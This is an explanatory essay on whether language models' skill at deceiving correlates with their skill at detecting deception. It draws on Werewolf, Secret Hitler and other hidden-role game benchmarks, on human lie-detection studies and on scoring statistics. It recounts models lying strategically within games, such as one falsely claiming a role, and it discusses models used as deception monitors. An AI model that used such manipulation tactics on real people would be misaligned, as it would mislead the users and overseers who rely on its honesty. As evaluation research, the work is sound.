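# Are deceiving and detecting deception one skill? Evidence from social-deduction games

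## The question and the games used to answer it

In social-deduction games such as Werewolf and Among Us, some players hold a secret and lie to protect it, while the others try to work out who is lying. In recent years, researchers have had large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play these games against one another. The game software records every hidden role and the rules determine who wins, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the transcript. Because a model can play either side, researchers can give it separate scores for deceiving and detecting. Deceiving here means causing other players to hold false beliefs, for example about one's role or cards, and detecting means correctly identifying which players or statements are deceptive.

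The practical question is whether a model's score at deceiving predicts its score at detecting deception. If it does, an evaluator needs to run only half of the tests, but a developer who wants a model to watch other models for deception has to accept that the best candidate is probably a capable liar too. If it doesn't, each capability needs its own test, and a poor detection score is no evidence that a model deceives badly.

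### Six-player Werewolf

Werewolf is a hidden-role game in which an informed minority conceals its allegiance from an uninformed majority. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, which reports on a tournament between language models, describes a six-player version. Two players are werewolves and four are villagers. One villager is the Seer, another is the Witch, and the other two have no special powers. Before the first night, the players elect a mayor, who breaks tied votes.

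At night the Seer picks one player and privately learns that player's role. The wolves then choose a victim, conferring in a channel that only they can read. The Witch moves last. She has one potion that saves the wolves' victim and one that kills a player of her choice, and can use each once per game.

In the morning the game master announces only who has died, if anyone. Three rounds of discussion follow, and each player may speak once per round to accuse, defend or analyse. Then everyone votes, and the player with the most votes leaves the game. Nights and days alternate until one side wins. The villagers win if they remove both wolves, and the wolves win if there are as many wolves as villagers.

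That leaves the village little room for error. Suppose the Witch uses neither potion. The wolves kill one villager on the first night, so two wolves face three villagers in the morning. If the village votes out one of its own, the sides are equal and the village loses. If it votes out a wolf, the other wolf kills again that night, leaving one wolf and two villagers, who will lose if they then vote out a villager. Details vary between versions. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a collection of 22 games for testing language models, keeps a player's role hidden after death, whereas Foaster's rules have players reveal their role when they are voted out.

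The two sides start with very different knowledge. A wolf knows its partner, so it knows by elimination that the other four are villagers, though not which of them is the Seer. It has to talk like someone who lacks that knowledge, steer votes towards innocent players, and sometimes vote against its own partner to look honest. An ordinary villager knows only its own role and has to compare what people say with how they vote and who dies. The Seer learns one fact for certain each night but still has to persuade the others of it, and if it speaks up, the wolves learn whom to kill next.

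In one of Foaster's games, the model Kimi-K2 played a wolf named Hugo. Nobody had died in the night, and the game master had not named a target, so only the wolves and the Witch could know who had been attacked. Hugo wondered aloud why the wolves had chosen Alice, and she asked how he could know that. He claimed to be the Witch and to have saved her, reasoning privately that the real Witch might stay silent to avoid exposing herself. Many of the players believed him, and the Witch eventually had to use her death potion to counter his claim.

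### How the other games differ

Among Us adds movement and tasks. In the text version that *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes, Crewmates carry out tasks around a map while a few Impostors try to kill them, and in between everyone meets to discuss suspicions and vote on whom to eject. Crewmates can win without detecting anyone by finishing all their tasks, and an Impostor can survive by killing where nobody is looking. In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) built a version whose simulator records every player's path, so a researcher can check players' alibis against where they went.

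In Resistance and its variant Avalon, no player is eliminated. A leader proposes a team for a mission, all players vote on the proposal, and a hidden Spy on an approved team can make the mission fail. The evidence is therefore a growing record of who proposed, approved and served on each team.

In Spyfall and Chameleon, the deceiver knows less than the other players, not more. Every player except one knows a secret, a location in Spyfall or a word in Chameleon, and the remaining player has to pretend to know it. The majority also has something to hide. In Chameleon, players' clues must convince their allies that they know the word without giving it away, because a Chameleon who is caught may still guess it.

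Liar's Dice is a bluffing game without secret teams. Players roll dice that only they can see and take turns claiming how many dice on the whole table show a given face. The next player must either raise the claim or challenge it. Everyone both deceives and detects in the same game, and much of the detecting is arithmetic. With three players and five dice each, as in *SOCIALGYM*, a player who holds one four and hears a claim of six fours can work out that the other ten dice have only about a 1.5 per cent chance of containing at least five more. In Coup, players similarly claim to hold a card that permits an action, and others may challenge the claim.

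### A shared skill, in numbers

A latent skill is an ability that nobody observes directly. Researchers infer it because it would explain why several scores rise and fall together. The simplest version of the claim that deceiving and detecting are one skill is a model with a single such factor:

deceiving score = a × skill + error

detecting score = b × skill + error

The numbers a and b measure how strongly each score depends on the skill. "Error" covers everything else, including luck, the opponents a model drew, and any talent that matters for only one of the two tasks.

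If the skill and both scores are standardized to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the models, the correlation between the two scores is the average of their product. Multiplying the two right-hand sides gives four terms. If the errors are independent of the skill and of each other, the three terms that contain an error average to zero. The fourth is a × b × skill², and the average of skill² is 1, so the correlation between deceiving and detecting is a × b.

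If both scores depend strongly on the skill, say a = b = 0.8, the correlation is 0.64. If the detecting score measures the skill poorly, with b = 0.3, the correlation drops to 0.24, even though both scores still depend on the same skill. A modest correlation is therefore consistent with the one-skill view, but a sizeable one does not establish it, because something other than a skill specific to deception can raise both scores.

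The obvious candidate is general ability, because a model that reasons better and keeps track of a long conversation should play better in any role. Suppose general ability is independent of the deception skill and contributes to the deceiving score with weight g and to the detecting score with weight h. The correlation becomes (a × b) + (g × h). If g = h = 0.7 and there is no shared deception skill, the two scores still correlate at 0.49. This is a real concern because He and colleagues found that ratings in hidden-role games, with both sides pooled, correlate at 0.76 to 0.81 with two tests of general knowledge and reasoning across their ten models.

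### The case for one skill and the case for two

The argument for one skill starts from theory of mind, the capacity to represent what others know and believe. A liar needs it to judge what the listener will find plausible, and a detector needs it to judge whether a speaker could know what they have just said. Hugo slipped because he lost track of what an ordinary villager would know, and Alice caught him by keeping track of it. Researchers also use theory of mind to study both deception and detection. *AVCORP* (2026), a collection of utterances labelled by deceptive tactic, adds reasoning about nested beliefs to those labels in order to train detectors, and builds on an earlier formal model of deceptive agents that includes theory of mind. Knowledge of lying also seems to transfer to detection. When He and colleagues had the model GPT-5-mini write a Werewolf playbook from its own past games,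 its advice on deceiving included the warning that inconsistency is the fastest way to be exposed. A villager could use the same warning to decide whom to suspect.

The argument for two skills is that deceiving and detecting deception seem to require different kinds of work. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, describes the contrast in Blood on the Clocktower, a more elaborate relative of Werewolf. The evil players know their teammates and have to agree on a plausible story about the information so far, then maintain it as new information arrives. The good players do not know who is on which team, and have to weigh overlapping pieces of evidence while allowing for some of it to be false. The liar therefore knows the truth and chooses among falsehoods, while the detector has to infer the truth from the players' claims. A model could be inventive and consistent when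 lying but careless when judging evidence.

One of Patel's games shows how demanding lying can be. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran the evil team, whose leader, the Demon, posed as an Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil. The Demon then accused one of its own minions, who had suggested the idea, and the village executed the minion. A good player used his power to confirm that the minion had been evil, and the village came to trust the Demon more than any other player. Very little of this resembles catching a liar. But the plan also worked because the evil team predicted what the village would conclude from a true report. That again requires theory of mind, so the example gives some support to both views.

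Two complications weaken the usual argument that deceiving and detecting deception are separate skills. First, the roles overlap in practice. In Werewolf, the wolves try to work out who the Seer is, and a Seer who cannot persuade anyone is of little use to the village. Second, the deceiving side does not always know more. In Spyfall and Chameleon, the deceiver lacks the crucial fact and has to infer it from what the others say. If the difference in knowledge is what separates the skills, the separation should look different in those games.

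If deceiving and detecting deception are one skill, a and b are above zero wherever players have to do both. The two scores should then be positively correlated in every game, even among models of equal general ability. The skill should also carry over between games, so that good liars in Resistance tend to be good at finding the Spy in Spyfall. If they are two skills, the raw correlation may still be positive, but it should fall to about zero after controlling for general ability.

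Neither prediction includes a negative correlation. A sign flip (a positive correlation in one game and a negative one in another) would count against the one-skill view, but two separate skills would not explain it either. One would have to look for the cause in the games' rules or in how researchers computed the scores.

Correcting for general ability can also remove part of the skill that deceiving and detecting deception may share. The hidden-role ratings of He and colleagues correlate more closely with tests of theory of mind (0.87 to 0.90) than with tests of general knowledge. If models' theory of mind improves along with their general ability, the corrected correlation will understate the shared skill. A correlation near zero after the correction is therefore weaker evidence for two skills than it first appears.

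### Average levels are a different matter

Much of the writing on these games is instead about whether language models are better at deceiving than at detecting deception. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), a Werewolf benchmark with eight players, starts from the hypothesis that "deception scales more quickly than detection". *Among Us: A Sandbox for Agentic Deception*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws a similar conclusion from how often newer models win as Impostor and as Crewmate. These claims are about the average level of each skill and how fast it rises, so they leave open whether the models that deceive best also detect best.

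A difference in average scores does not show whether two abilities are correlated. If three models scored 60, 70 and 80 at deceiving and 20, 30 and 40 at detecting, they would be far better at deceiving, but the correlation between their scores would be 1. If their detecting scores were 75, 60 and 75 instead, both averages would be 70, but the correlation would be zero. Abilities can also correlate when they improve at different speeds. Two abilities that both grow with model size will correlate across models of different sizes even if one grows twice as fast.

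Propensity, which is how often a model chooses to deceive, is separate from skill at deceiving and skill at detecting deception. A model may lie in most of its turns and fool nobody. We therefore learn little about either skill by comparing how often models lie with how often they catch lies.

Whether models score higher at deceiving or detecting also depends on how hard the rules make each role. The LessWrong post rescales its chart because being a good Crewmate was a bit harder than being a good Impostor in its setup. In Chameleon, He and colleagues found that the Chameleon's side rates 200 points higher on Elo, the rating scale from chess, even when every player moves at random. This kind of advantage can make a whole group of models look better at deceiving than at detecting. It does not affect the correlation between the two, because adding the same 200 points to every model's deceiving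 score doesn't change the models' order or the gaps between them.

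## What studies of people found

Psychologists were studying whether good liars are also good lie detectors decades before language models could be tested for it. Most of their experiments test only detection. Participants watch, hear or read statements recorded by other people and decide which are lies. Only a few studies have scored the same people on both lying and detecting lies, and their results conflict.

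### The Deceptive Interaction Task

The main evidence that people who deceive well also detect deception well comes from a group game called the Deceptive Interaction Task. In *You can't kid a kidder*, Wright, Berry and Bird (2012) tested 51 adults with it, in nine groups of five and one of six. Members of a group did not know each other beforehand. Everyone first filled in a survey on ten topics, such as whether to ban smoking in public places, so the researchers knew what each person really thought.

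The group then sat in a circle and played in short turns. The experimenter gave one person, the sender, a face-down card with a topic and an instruction to lie or tell the truth. The sender read it and spent about 20 seconds giving a true or false opinion and some arguments for it. The others, as judges, each marked the opinion as true or false. The sender changed at random from turn to turn. Everyone made 10 or 20 statements, half of them lies, though the experimenters did not mention the even split. The most credible sender and the most accurate judge each won £50, so people had a reason to try hard in both roles.

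Wright and colleagues scored each judge by comparing the share of lies they called lies with the share of truths they called lies. They converted both rates to positions on the normal curve and took the difference, a measure called d′ ("d-prime"). Someone who guesses scores about zero, whether they tend to be trusting or suspicious. The researchers scored each sender with the same formula, using the group's verdicts on that person's statements. Better deceivers have lower scores because others were less able to tell their lies from their truths.

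This definition of a good deceiver is narrow. Suppose listeners believe 80 per cent of what Anna says, whether or not it is true, which gives her a d′ of zero. They believe 40 per cent of Ben's lies and only 20 per cent of his truths, which gives him a d′ of about −0.59. Ben counts as the better deceiver, although his lies are believed half as often as Anna's and she would be the more dangerous wolf in Werewolf. Wright and colleagues scored general credibility like Anna's separately, and it did not correlate significantly with skill at detecting lies.

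The two d′ scores correlated at −0.348. Low sender scores are good, so the negative sign means that better detectors tended to be better deceivers. Wright and colleagues took this as evidence for a "deception-general ability" that helps people in both roles. The relationship is modest, and the two scores share about 12 per cent of their variation. The reported p-value of 0.006 fits a one-tailed test, which counts only results in the expected direction. The two-tailed value is about 0.012. With the sign reversed so that positive means a shared ability, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.57, so the result is compatible with anything from a negligible link to a strong one.

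Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the usual formula treats the 51 participants as independent. Judges heard only the other members of their own group, so one very bad liar raised the detection scores of everyone else in the group. In the extreme case, where people differ only in how well they lie and the scores contain no other noise, the correct interval would be about 40 per cent wider, enough to include zero.

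### What the shared ability might be

Wright and colleagues looked for an explanation in intelligence and emotional ability but found none. They gave 31 of the participants an IQ test, and its correlations with the deception scores were all below 0.184. In a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. Neither empathy nor the ability to identify and describe one's own feelings showed a link, but the researchers measured both with questionnaires, which record how people see themselves. They did not test theory of mind, which they name as one possible source of the shared ability.

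A larger study suggests that intelligence does matter for lying. Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues (2023), in *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?*, had 400 people each argue for and against their real view on one topic aloud and on another in writing. Three raters read each statement or its transcript and judged whether it was true. The researchers also measured working memory, task switching, verbal fluency and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar reasoning problems. Only fluid intelligence correlated with credible lying, and only in the spoken statements, which participants had no time to prepare. The study tested only deceiving, so it does not show that intelligence produces the correlation between the two roles, but it does mean that 31 IQ scores are not enough to rule that out.

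Another possible explanation is practice. Reviewing their own experiment in *Deceptively simple*, Wright, Berry and Bird (2013) suggest that some people build a model of how liars behave, probably unconsciously. These people could use it both to control their own behaviour and to read other people's.

Such a model might plausibly include hesitation. In the 2012 experiment, senders took an average of 4.6 seconds to start speaking when they told the truth and 6.5 seconds when they lied. Senders with a smaller gap tended to be harder to catch, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. Someone who knows that liars hesitate could answer faster when lying and listen for pauses when judging. However, Wright and colleagues did not show that the best judges paid more attention to pauses, so the link between this cue and the shared ability is still a guess.

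### Attempts to repeat the result

Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015), in *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, ran the game again with 75 adults, this time on tablet computers. Each person made 16 statements and judged 64. The correlation was stronger, at −0.471, with an interval of about −0.63 to −0.27. The interval would still exclude zero if it were 40 per cent wider. Senders with a smaller gap in hesitation were again harder to catch, and this time the effect was significant, but the gap explained less than 6 per cent of the variation in how detectable they were.

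As a group, the judges in this second experiment got 51.5 per cent of statements right, which is not significantly different from chance. A correlation can exist at any average level, but when the average is this close to chance, many people will score below zero on d′, because they call truths lies more often than they call lies lies. The detecting score therefore ranked people at least partly by how badly they were misled. An evaluator who wants to find someone good at detecting lies needs evidence about people at the top of the scale, and a correlation across the whole group provides little.

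The second experiment also indirectly tested the practice explanation. Participants filled in a questionnaire on how acceptable they found lying. Those who found it more acceptable told lies that were harder to detect (a correlation of −0.245), perhaps because they lie more often and get better at it. They were no better at catching other people's lies (−0.022). If practice at lying built a skill that works in both roles, they should have been better at both. This evidence is weak because the researchers correlated five personality measures with four deception scores and found two significant correlations out of 20, when about one would be expected by chance.

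DePaulo and Rosenthal measured both abilities in 1979, as did Manstead, Wagner and MacDonald in 1986. Neither study found a significant relationship, although the 1986 correlation came close. Wright and colleagues, who had believed in 2012 that nobody had tested the question before, said their result had needed replication because of these two studies. They think the results may differ because the older tasks lacked social interaction. Their game is live and competitive, but neither description of the procedure includes a stage where judges can question the sender. If interaction is the reason, the part that matters must be something about speaking to people in the same room.

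Both positive results come from one research group using one task, and in 2013 the group wrote that the finding had yet to be tested in other laboratories. A later round-robin experiment did not support a deception-general ability. It found more variation among senders than among judges, and signs of one unusually transparent liar. In total, two closely related experiments found a positive link and three found no clear link. The two positive correlations average about 0.42, but that average applies only to the Deceptive Interaction Task, not to people in general.

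### Why judges are hard to rank

Deceiving ability can correlate with the ability to detect lies only if people differ in how well they detect them. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, combined earlier experiments and found that people correctly classify 54 per cent of statements on average. They recognise 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies, which reflects a general inclination to believe what others say.

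Everyone scores so close to 50 per cent that luck can easily change the ranking. If two judges would get 54 and 58 per cent right in the long run, the weaker one will still be level or ahead more than a third of the time after 64 statements each, as in the 2015 experiment.

If everybody in the 2015 experiment had guessed, their accuracy would have varied with a standard deviation of about 6.3 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 9.4, so luck alone doesn't seem to explain the spread. Some of the extra spread may come from the senders, because a judge in a group of poor liars had an easier job.

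Wright and colleagues cite a second meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, from 2008, in which judges' accuracy varied no more than chance would predict. People differed more in how easily others could detect their lies, and most in how credible they seemed, whether or not they were lying. Anna has this kind of credibility, which the sender's d′ is designed to exclude.

Young (2023), in *Are some people better liars, or are some lies more convincing?*, explains that studies of who lies well had not allowed for the possibility that some lies are easier to see through than others. Volz and colleagues (2023), in *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?*, collected several messages from each sender and more than 45,000 judgments, so they could separate the effect of the person from that of the message. Messages explained 21 per cent of the variation in accuracy, mostly because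 judges' accuracy differed between true and false messages. Senders did not differ in how detectable they were overall. This contradicts the earlier view that people vary more as liars than as judges, and some of the "good liars" in smaller studies may just have happened to produce a few convincing statements.

Differences between judges explained 12 per cent of the variation in whether they answered "lie" or "truth", but less than 0.01 per cent of the variation in whether they were correct. People vary in how suspicious they are, but hardly at all in how well they tell lies from truths. A stable tendency to trust or accuse is therefore not proof of a stable ability to detect lies.

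Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that would reappear if one repeated the measurement, and low reliability shrinks correlations. If a judge's skill explains 0.01 per cent of the variation in a single verdict, a score based on 64 verdicts has a reliability of about 0.006. Raising it to 0.5 would take about 10,000 verdicts per person. With a detecting score based on only 64 verdicts, even a perfect underlying link with deceiving would appear as a correlation of about 0.08 at most.

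Wright and colleagues observed correlations of 0.35 and 0.47 in size, far above that ceiling. Either live competition brings out differences between judges that other experiments miss, or the correlations are due in large part to chance and to the way group members affect each other's scores. The wide spread of scores in 2015 somewhat supports the first explanation. But the second experiment involved only 4,800 judgments, about a tenth as many as Volz and colleagues had, and each judge heard only four senders, which is a known weakness. *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size* reports that experiments with few senders may not replicate, and that results that depart from the usual 54 per cent appear only in smaller experiments.

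The reliability of a lie-detection score depends on the material as well as the judge. In *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009), university students judged videos in two sessions a week apart. Their performance was highly reliable when they judged children answering yes-no questions about whether they had misbehaved. When they judged adults giving true or invented accounts, scores in one session did not significantly predict scores in the other. A study that finds no correlation between deceiving and detecting may therefore have used material that doesn't produce stable detection scores.

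### From people to language models

Studies of people are compatible with a modest link between deceiving and detecting deception when strangers state opinions face to face, but they don't establish one. The positive results come from one group, and the detection scores in most other studies are too noisy to test for a link. Because of that noise, the studies that found no link are weak evidence that the two abilities are separate.

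None of these experiments used a hidden-role game. The closest human counterpart to a tournament between language models would be a record of the same people playing Werewolf or Mafia many times on each side. In the six-player game, a person is a wolf only a third of the time, so playing 50 games as a wolf would require about 150 games in all.

The tasks also call for different skills. In the Deceptive Interaction Task, a judge hears 20 seconds of speech about an opinion and has almost nothing to check it against. In Werewolf, players can compare claims with votes and deaths, and Alice caught Hugo from the content of his statements. Models that play by text cannot hear one another hesitate, so if pauses explain part of the correlation in humans, that part should be missing among models.

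The human experiments also controlled when people lied. The card instructed each sender to lie half of the time, so a person's propensity to deceive could not affect the score. Wright and colleagues justify this by arguing that people with a choice may tell only the lies they feel confident about. The precaution is sensible in a laboratory, but it excludes the judgment about when to lie and when the truth would work better. A model playing a wolf usually has to make that judgment, which could matter a great deal in a long game.

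Most importantly, a correlation depends on how the members of a group differ, and models do not differ in the ways that people do. General ability varies widely between language models, which could produce a strong correlation between deceiving and detecting in models even if people show none. Training could instead weaken the correlation. People practice both lying and judging others in everyday life, but a developer can train a model to detect deception, on a collection such as *AVCORP*, without giving it any practice at deceiving.

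## Scoring deceiving and detecting separately

Unlike the judges in the Deceptive Interaction Task, language models playing Werewolf usually don't have to say whom they believe. Researchers have to infer the scores for deceiving and detecting from other evidence, such as who wins, whom the players vote out, or what they answer when questioned in private. Some scoring methods create a false correlation between the two skills or reverse a real one.

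### Win rate by role

The simplest method is to count wins. A model's deceiving score is its win rate as a wolf, and its detecting score is its win rate as a villager. But players can win without deceiving or detecting well.

In the five-player version of Secret Hitler, for example, three Liberals face a Fascist and a player called Hitler, and only these two know who is who. Each round the players vote on a government of two, who enact a policy from a few cards that nobody else sees. The fascist side wins by enacting six fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected Chancellor once three are in force. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, Bauer (2026) had five models play at least 100 games each against four simple programs that keep a reputation score for every player and use it to choose their moves.

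The best model, R1 Distill 70B, won 97 per cent of its games as Hitler, while experienced humans playing one another won 54.5 per cent. Bauer attributes the model's result to its agreeable manner. Hitler's best plan is to behave like a cooperative Liberal until the others elect him, and chatbots learn to be cooperative anyway. As the ordinary Fascist, who has to manipulate people more actively, the same model won 59.3 per cent. If we pooled the two roles into one deceiving score, much of that score would reflect the model's politeness.

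Teammates and rules also affect win rates. A villager who identifies both wolves on the first day still loses if nobody listens. Agarwal and colleagues report that in the 100 games of *WOLF*, the eight-player Werewolf benchmark, the wolves won 70, the villagers won 10, and 20 ended without a declared winner. The rules may contribute as much to that imbalance as the players do.

Win rates are also noisy. A model that plays 100 games of Secret Hitler in random seats will be Hitler in only about 20 of them. If its true win rate as Hitler is 50 per cent, the standard error is 11 percentage points, so two equally good models could easily finish 15 points apart.

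### Ratings for each role

A win against a strong opponent should count for more than a win against a weak one. Role-conditional ratings allow for this by giving each model two numbers, fitted separately to its games on the deceiving side and on the detecting side. If model i plays the wolves and model j plays the village, the Elo formula for the wolves' chance of winning is

P(wolves win) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Tⱼ − Dᵢ)/400))

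where D is a deceiving rating and T is a detecting rating. Equal ratings give the wolves a 50 per cent chance, a lead of 100 points gives them 64 per cent, and a lead of 200 gives them 76 per cent. The Bradley–Terry model is the same equation on a different scale, with the logarithm of the odds equal to Dᵢ − Tⱼ. In practice, the main difference is in the fitting. Elo ratings usually move a little after every game, so they depend on the order of play, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit uses all the games at once. A language model doesn't improve between games unless someone retrains it or gives it notes, so the order should carry no information.

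In a hypothetical example, three models each play both sides against the other two, but never against themselves. The formula gives the win rates in the table.

| Model | Deceiving rating | Detecting rating | Wins as wolves | Wins as village |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1600 | 1500 | 63% | 57% |
| B | 1500 | 1400 | 43% | 37% |
| C | 1400 | 1600 | 43% | 57% |

B and C win equally often as wolves, although B is 100 points better. C faces weaker opponents because it runs the best village and never plays against it. The ratings recover the difference from the games against A's village, where B wins 50 per cent and C wins 36 per cent. Across the three models, the two ratings correlate at −0.5, but leaving out self-play makes the two win rates correlate at +0.5.

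The bias shrinks with more models, since each model then misses only one opponent out of many, but it can still be noticeable. If deceiving and detecting are unrelated, vary equally across ten models, and have additive effects on the result, the raw averages from a tournament without self-play will still correlate at about 0.22. This is a good reason to use ratings rather than win rates when testing for a shared skill.

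The formula needs two clear sides, and it is harder to apply when a different model plays each seat. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses TrueSkill, a rating system that also handles games where several players compete individually. It gives each model a skill estimate with a margin of uncertainty and updates both after each game. But the published ranking gives each model one rating for everything it does, so it can't show whether models that deceive well also detect deception well. Even separate ratings for each role measure only how often a model wins, and they have the other weaknesses of win rates.

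### A table of liars and detectors

*Beyond Static Truthfulness Benchmarks* proposes a more direct test based on the party game Two Truths and One Lie. One model writes two true statements and a false one, and another has to pick out the lie. Every model plays both roles, and a table with a row for each liar and a column for each detector records the share of that liar's lies that the detector caught. A liar's LieScore is the average share missed across its row, and a detector's DetectScore is the average share caught down its column.

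This has some advantages over a full game. There are no teammates, the liar can't avoid lying, and the detector can't score well by calling everything a lie, because it must pick exactly one of three statements. Random guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

The main weakness is that the game also tests knowledge. A detector may miss a lie about the population of an obscure town simply because it doesn't know the figure. A liar with poor knowledge may get one of its "truths" wrong, which leaves the detector with two false statements to choose from. Knowing more facts therefore helps with both lying and detecting, and could produce a positive correlation between them without any skill specific to deception.

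### Why self-play builds in a negative correlation

The same kind of table shows what goes wrong when researchers test each model only against copies of itself. Here are three invented models, with the percentage of each liar's lies that each detector catches:

| Liar | Caught by A | Caught by B | Caught by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 90 | 70 | 50 |

A catches the most lies whichever model is lying, and its own lies are the hardest to catch whichever model is judging. In self-play, however, each model judges only its own lies. A catches 70 per cent of them, so it gets away with only 30 per cent. B scores 60 for detecting and 40 for deceiving, and C scores 50 for both, so A appears to be the best detector but the worst deceiver.

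The correlation in this example is exactly −1, and it would be −1 with almost any other numbers. This is because both scores come from the same cell, where every lie a model catches is also one of its own lies that failed. If we use only the cells where different models meet, the LieScores are 60, 40 and 20, the DetectScores are 85, 60 and 35, and the correlation is +1.

Win rates have the same problem. If one model plays every seat in Werewolf and the wolves win 70 per cent of the games, the village can win at most 30 per cent. Less direct measures reduce the effect, since a villager can lose a game despite good judgement, but the correlation is still biased towards being negative. A tournament that mixes self-play and cross-play will have a weaker form of this bias.

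In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025), GPT-5 was the best model at identifying the chameleon in the Chameleon game, so a GPT-5 chameleon playing among its own copies faced the strongest detectors. When it played among copies of another model, they caught it less often than they caught a chameleon of their own model. GPT-5 was therefore good at both blending in and detecting, which self-play alone would have obscured.

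Cross-play is also complicated because models don't always interpret one another's messages in the same way. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five models announce their moves before playing games for points. Some models treated the announcements as commitments and others as cheap talk. In mixed groups, this produced gaps in earnings that appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. A model may therefore deceive one opponent easily and another hardly at all, and a single deceiving score averages over those differences.

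### Separating suspicion from sensitivity

Response bias, a general tendency to trust or to accuse, can make a detecting score misleading even when the opponents are well chosen. The d′ score from the Deceptive Interaction Task, also called sensitivity, guards against this. It comes from signal-detection theory, a set of methods for studying decisions made on uncertain evidence, which also measures the bias itself with a number called the criterion, c. If H is the share of liars that a player accuses (the hit rate) and F is the share of honest players that it accuses (the false-alarm rate), then

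d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z is the conversion to the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A negative c means that it accuses readily, and a positive c that it is reluctant to accuse.

A model that accuses everyone catches every liar but also accuses every honest player. Counting only caught liars would make it look like a perfect detector. Because z is infinite at 100 per cent, researchers usually substitute a slightly lower figure. If both rates are set to 99 per cent, both z values are 2.33. This gives a d′ of 0, which means the model cannot tell liars from honest players, and a c of −2.33, which means it is extremely biased towards accusing.

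A model that accuses 60 per cent of liars and 20 per cent of honest players has a d′ of about 1.1. A more cautious model that accuses 30 per cent of liars and 5 per cent of honest players has about the same d′, although it catches only half as many liars. The cautious model may only need to be told to accuse players on weaker evidence.

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of detection because it depends on how many liars there are. A villager in six-player Werewolf faces two wolves and three other villagers. A villager that accuses everyone is right 40 per cent of the time and one that trusts everyone is right 60 per cent, though neither can tell wolves from villagers. Comparing votes is safer when the rules force every player to name exactly one suspect.

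### Labels on single statements

A game of Werewolf has one result but dozens of statements, so scoring statements gives far more data than scoring results. In *WOLF*, the speaker privately records after each statement whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether it left something out, distorted a fact, diverted attention or invented something. Every other player gives a verdict on the statement and a suspicion score from 0 to 1.

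Each player's running suspicion of another is 70 per cent the newest score and 30 per cent the previous value. If Alice's suspicion of Hugo is 0.2 and she rates his next statement 0.9, her suspicion rises to 0.69. Researchers can use these scores to credit a villager who sees through a lie even if the village loses.

This scoring is weak because the speaker decides what counts as a lie. Villagers labelled 107 of their 150 statements as deceptive (71 per cent), and wolves labelled 56 of 74 (76 per cent). Villagers have very little to lie about, but Agarwal and colleagues explain that the villagers were admitting to hedging and cautious omissions. An observer's detection score therefore depends partly on whether it shares the speaker's idea of deception. If a wolf lies but labels the statement honest, an observer who correctly flags the lie is marked wrong.

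The published counts also conflict. Agarwal and colleagues' NeurIPS summary reports 7,230 statements from 100 games, but the full paper reports 7,320. The detailed results give an average of 32.4 analysed statements per game, which would make 3,240 over 100 games, but the stated total is 324. Wolves lie in 31 per cent of turns according to the headline figure, but the breakdown by role gives more than twice that rate. The team has released its logs, so others could resolve these conflicts, but until someone does, the exact figures deserve little weight.

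The verdicts still show how to apply signal-detection theory. Across the roles, observers flagged 702 deceptive statements and missed 526, and they flagged 213 honest statements and accepted 270. That gives a hit rate of 57 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 44 per cent, so d′ is only about 0.33 and c is close to zero.

Agarwal and colleagues describe the observers as cautious because 71 to 73 per cent of the statements they flagged were deceptive, but they missed many lies. The observers' criterion doesn't support that description, since they also flagged nearly half of all honest statements. About 72 per cent of the judged statements were deceptive, so about 72 per cent of statements flagged by coin toss would be deceptive too. Calling every statement a lie would give an overall accuracy of 72 per cent, compared with the observers' 57 per cent by these counts or the 52 per cent that the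 paper reports.

*WOLF* breaks its results down by role rather than by model, so they can't show whether the best deceivers are also the best detectors. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) uses similar labels to compare named models. It finds that models differ sharply in how often they report deceiving as the Doctor, an honest role that protects other players. A score based on self-reported lies would reflect these differences whether or not the lies fooled anyone.

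### An outside judge

Another way to score deception without depending on the opponents is to have the same judge read every transcript. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, did this with Mafia, a game much like Werewolf. They simulated 35 ten-player games in which GPT-4o played every seat, and took 28 human games from an existing collection. GPT-4-Turbo read each transcript up to a given day, with the roles removed, and picked two players as the mafia. They took lower accuracy to mean better deception.

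GPT-4-Turbo named at least one of the two mafia players in 52 per cent of the model transcripts and 59 per cent of the human ones. Random guessing would do so in about 38 and 40 per cent, respectively. GPT-4-Turbo named both players in 8 per cent of the model transcripts and 13 per cent of the human ones. Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people.

The evidence for this is weak. The percentages come from 111 model transcripts and 87 human ones, but these are the same games cut off at different days, so they aren't independent. Even if they were, 52 and 59 per cent would be less than one standard error apart. On the fourth day the order reverses, to 78 per cent for models and 62.5 per cent for humans, but only nine model games and eight human games lasted that long.

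The transcripts also differ in ways that have nothing to do with lying. The models wrote about 110 words per message and humans about six. The models also sent more messages, so their average transcript is nearly 70 times as long as a human one. GPT-4-Turbo may have had trouble finding the relevant evidence in so much text, or it may be less likely to judge players deceptive when they write in the polished style of a model.

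The method also treats everything a mafia player says as a lie, including true remarks. And it measures only deceiving, since GPT-4-Turbo is the only detector. To score detecting, one could give many models the same transcripts and compare their guesses. Neither score would then depend on how a model's own copies behave, which removes the self-play problem. But a model that only reads transcripts can't question players, as Alice did to catch Hugo.

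### Bluffs and challenges

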